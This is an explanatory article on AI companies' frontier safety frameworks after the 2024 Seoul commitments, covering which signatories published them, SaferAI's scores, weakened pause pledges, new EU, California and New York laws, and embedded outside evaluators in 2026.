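The Paris AI summit opened on 10 February 2025. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that its programme had no place for the frameworks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that presentations on the frameworks still took place, hastily arranged by the participating organisations in hotels around the city.

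Neither commentator was neutral. Campos works for SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades safety frameworks, and GovAI had recently invited Ó hÉigeartaigh onto its board. But their accounts are consistent. The practical loss was that a company that had published nothing did not have to explain this on the main stage to the governments that had announced its promise.

The politics had also changed since Seoul. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and both the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that steering the next summit, in India, back towards safety would be a mistake, and that the subject needed its own meetings. GovAI expected to organise more policy events in 2025, but did not announce a second conference on safety frameworks in its annual report.

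### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not fully kept the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, divided the Midas Project's results into six companies that had fully complied, four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short.

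The last six were probably the original signatories with no real framework, since the number matches METR's list. The table below combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with its March 2025 count and covers all 20 companies that had signed by the summit.

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework, by March 2025 (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
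| Something related (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

All three Chinese signatories are in the bottom row. 01.AI and MiniMax had some excuse, since the UK government added them to its list only days before the summit, but Zhipu.ai had almost nine months.

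The deadline had some effect. Meta published its first framework in the week before the summit, and Google DeepMind published a revised one. But both companies qualified their commitments. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable", and Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own measures might depend on other companies adopting similar ones.

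xAI had only a draft ready and gave itself until 10 May to finish it. It missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version came out in August. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it no longer contained the specific capability thresholds in the draft. In July, between the two versions, xAI had released Grok 4, a model whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft thresholds. Whatever xAI's reasons were, this is what critics of self-set thresholds worry about: a model passes the line, and then the line disappears.

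### The count since March 2025

Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that at least 12 companies had frameworks and that the number had more than doubled that year. METR had already counted 12 in March, and its count was still 12 when it updated its comparison in December 2025, the latest full count. Nearly all of the growth therefore came in the weeks around the Paris deadline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper from July 2026, still relies on METR's figure.

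Companies that already had a framework kept revising it. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026 alone. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in July 2026, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had never signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

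The count of twelve is also generous, since METR found that only nine of the policies set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy deals mainly with everyday harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere explicitly left out nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves because it considered research on the likelihood of such dangers immature. That is a defensible view of the evidence, but the Seoul commitments were about severe risks, and Cohere's policy is very different from the kind of document they described.

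### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, all from SaferAI, published the most detailed assessment of the twelve in December 2025 and have since revised it. They based 65 criteria on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it is willing to accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage or a description of a scenario.

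Each company received a score between 0% and 100% on each criterion, for 780 scores in all. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

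Stelling and colleagues graded only what the frameworks promised, so these percentages do not measure how safe a company is. A company with good private practices could score badly because its document was vague, or score well on a detailed document that it ignored. They also checked whether a process existed without judging its quality, so a company could score well for having thresholds that were far too high. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

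The more useful result is the "peer ceiling", which combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. It was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying what its competitors already promise. For governance, the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%, so good practices exist but most companies have not adopted them. For risk analysis, the ceiling was only 39%, which suggests that nobody has worked out how to do it well.

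Many of the weaknesses fall under questions that AISI and GovAI had put on the conference's agenda a year earlier.

| Topic at the conference | What Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | Seven of 12 companies scored 10% or less on allowing for how fine-tuning and added tools can make a model more capable |
| Threat modelling | Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and nobody gave probabilities |
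| Thresholds | Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept |
| Safeguards | Six companies scored 10% or less on checking that their safeguards still worked |
| Governance inside companies | Seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight on having an executive in charge of risk |
| Third-party scrutiny | All 12 scored zero on letting outside evaluators report without interference |

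The match shows that the hosts had picked the right questions. It does not mean that the conference failed, since participants may have proposed good answers that companies did not adopt. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company described a proper process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had yet thought of, a gap that the agenda had barely covered.

### Whether the frameworks changed anything

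Some evidence suggests that frameworks affect what companies do. Bengio and colleagues noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models in 2025 with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The companies paid for additional security and monitoring before anyone had proved the danger, which is how a framework should work. However, this evidence comes from the companies' own reports, and they still released the models.

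However, Bengio and colleagues said there was no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for connecting a model's capabilities to that level. They cited a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. The companies had done best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, although weight security is half of what a framework is supposed to provide.

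The full *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026. Its contributors disagreed about how severe the risks might become and whether current practices would be adequate, though they broadly agreed that risk management techniques were "improving but insufficient".

### The retreat from promises to pause

By mid-2026, the strongest of the Seoul commitments, the promise to stop if a risk could not be contained, was in doubt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C.

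The institute reported that these three companies and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. It urged Anthropic to reverse the changes to its pause commitments made in the February 2026 version of its policy. Reviewers also complained that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the findings to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

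The institute is an advocate, and one of its indicators was whether companies had endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. But the wording of a policy is easy to check, and the trend is hard to dispute. The companies do have an argument that one company's restraint achieves little if a rival offers an equally dangerous model without safeguards, because misusers will use that model instead. Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its requirements for this reason in October 2024.

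But every company can make the same argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry without any company appearing to break its word. The Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do. Only a law or an agreement that binds every company would solve this problem.

### Laws that require a framework

The European Union, California and New York have turned parts of the Seoul commitments into legal duties, but in quite different ways.

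The European Union's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, a company must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, with at least one tier above the level its model has reached. Most of the voluntary frameworks set considerably less strict thresholds.

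The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral AI signed even though it had ignored the Seoul deadline. The Code requires it to supply its framework to the AI Office, but its signature does not guarantee that the framework will be published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expected full enforcement in mid-2026 and considered it too early to judge the Code's effects.

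The Code has a link to the conference through Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, who began serving as a vice-chair in its drafting in 2024. No public record shows that the conference influenced the text.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risks, and it must also cover models used only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

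This adds the penalty that the Seoul commitments lacked, but the sum is small for companies of this size, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also reward vagueness, because a company can be caught breaking a promise to pause at a measurable threshold but can't be caught if it only says it "may consider" pausing. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, alongside its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

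New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of the three sets a single level of danger at which every company must stop. Companies still choose most of their own thresholds, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but in Europe and California they must now write them down and are accountable to a public authority.

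### Outside assessors in late 2026

Companies gave a more substantial answer to the conference's questions about third-party scrutiny two years later. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. None of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study had promised such an arrangement. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

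Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stricter than it is, because banks cannot refuse their examiners and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. METR and Apollo Research had both been invited to the 2024 conference. METR also invented the kind of policy that it may now have to judge. The two companies both chose METR, so the supply of qualified assessors is evidently still small.

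On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no common standard for the first month.
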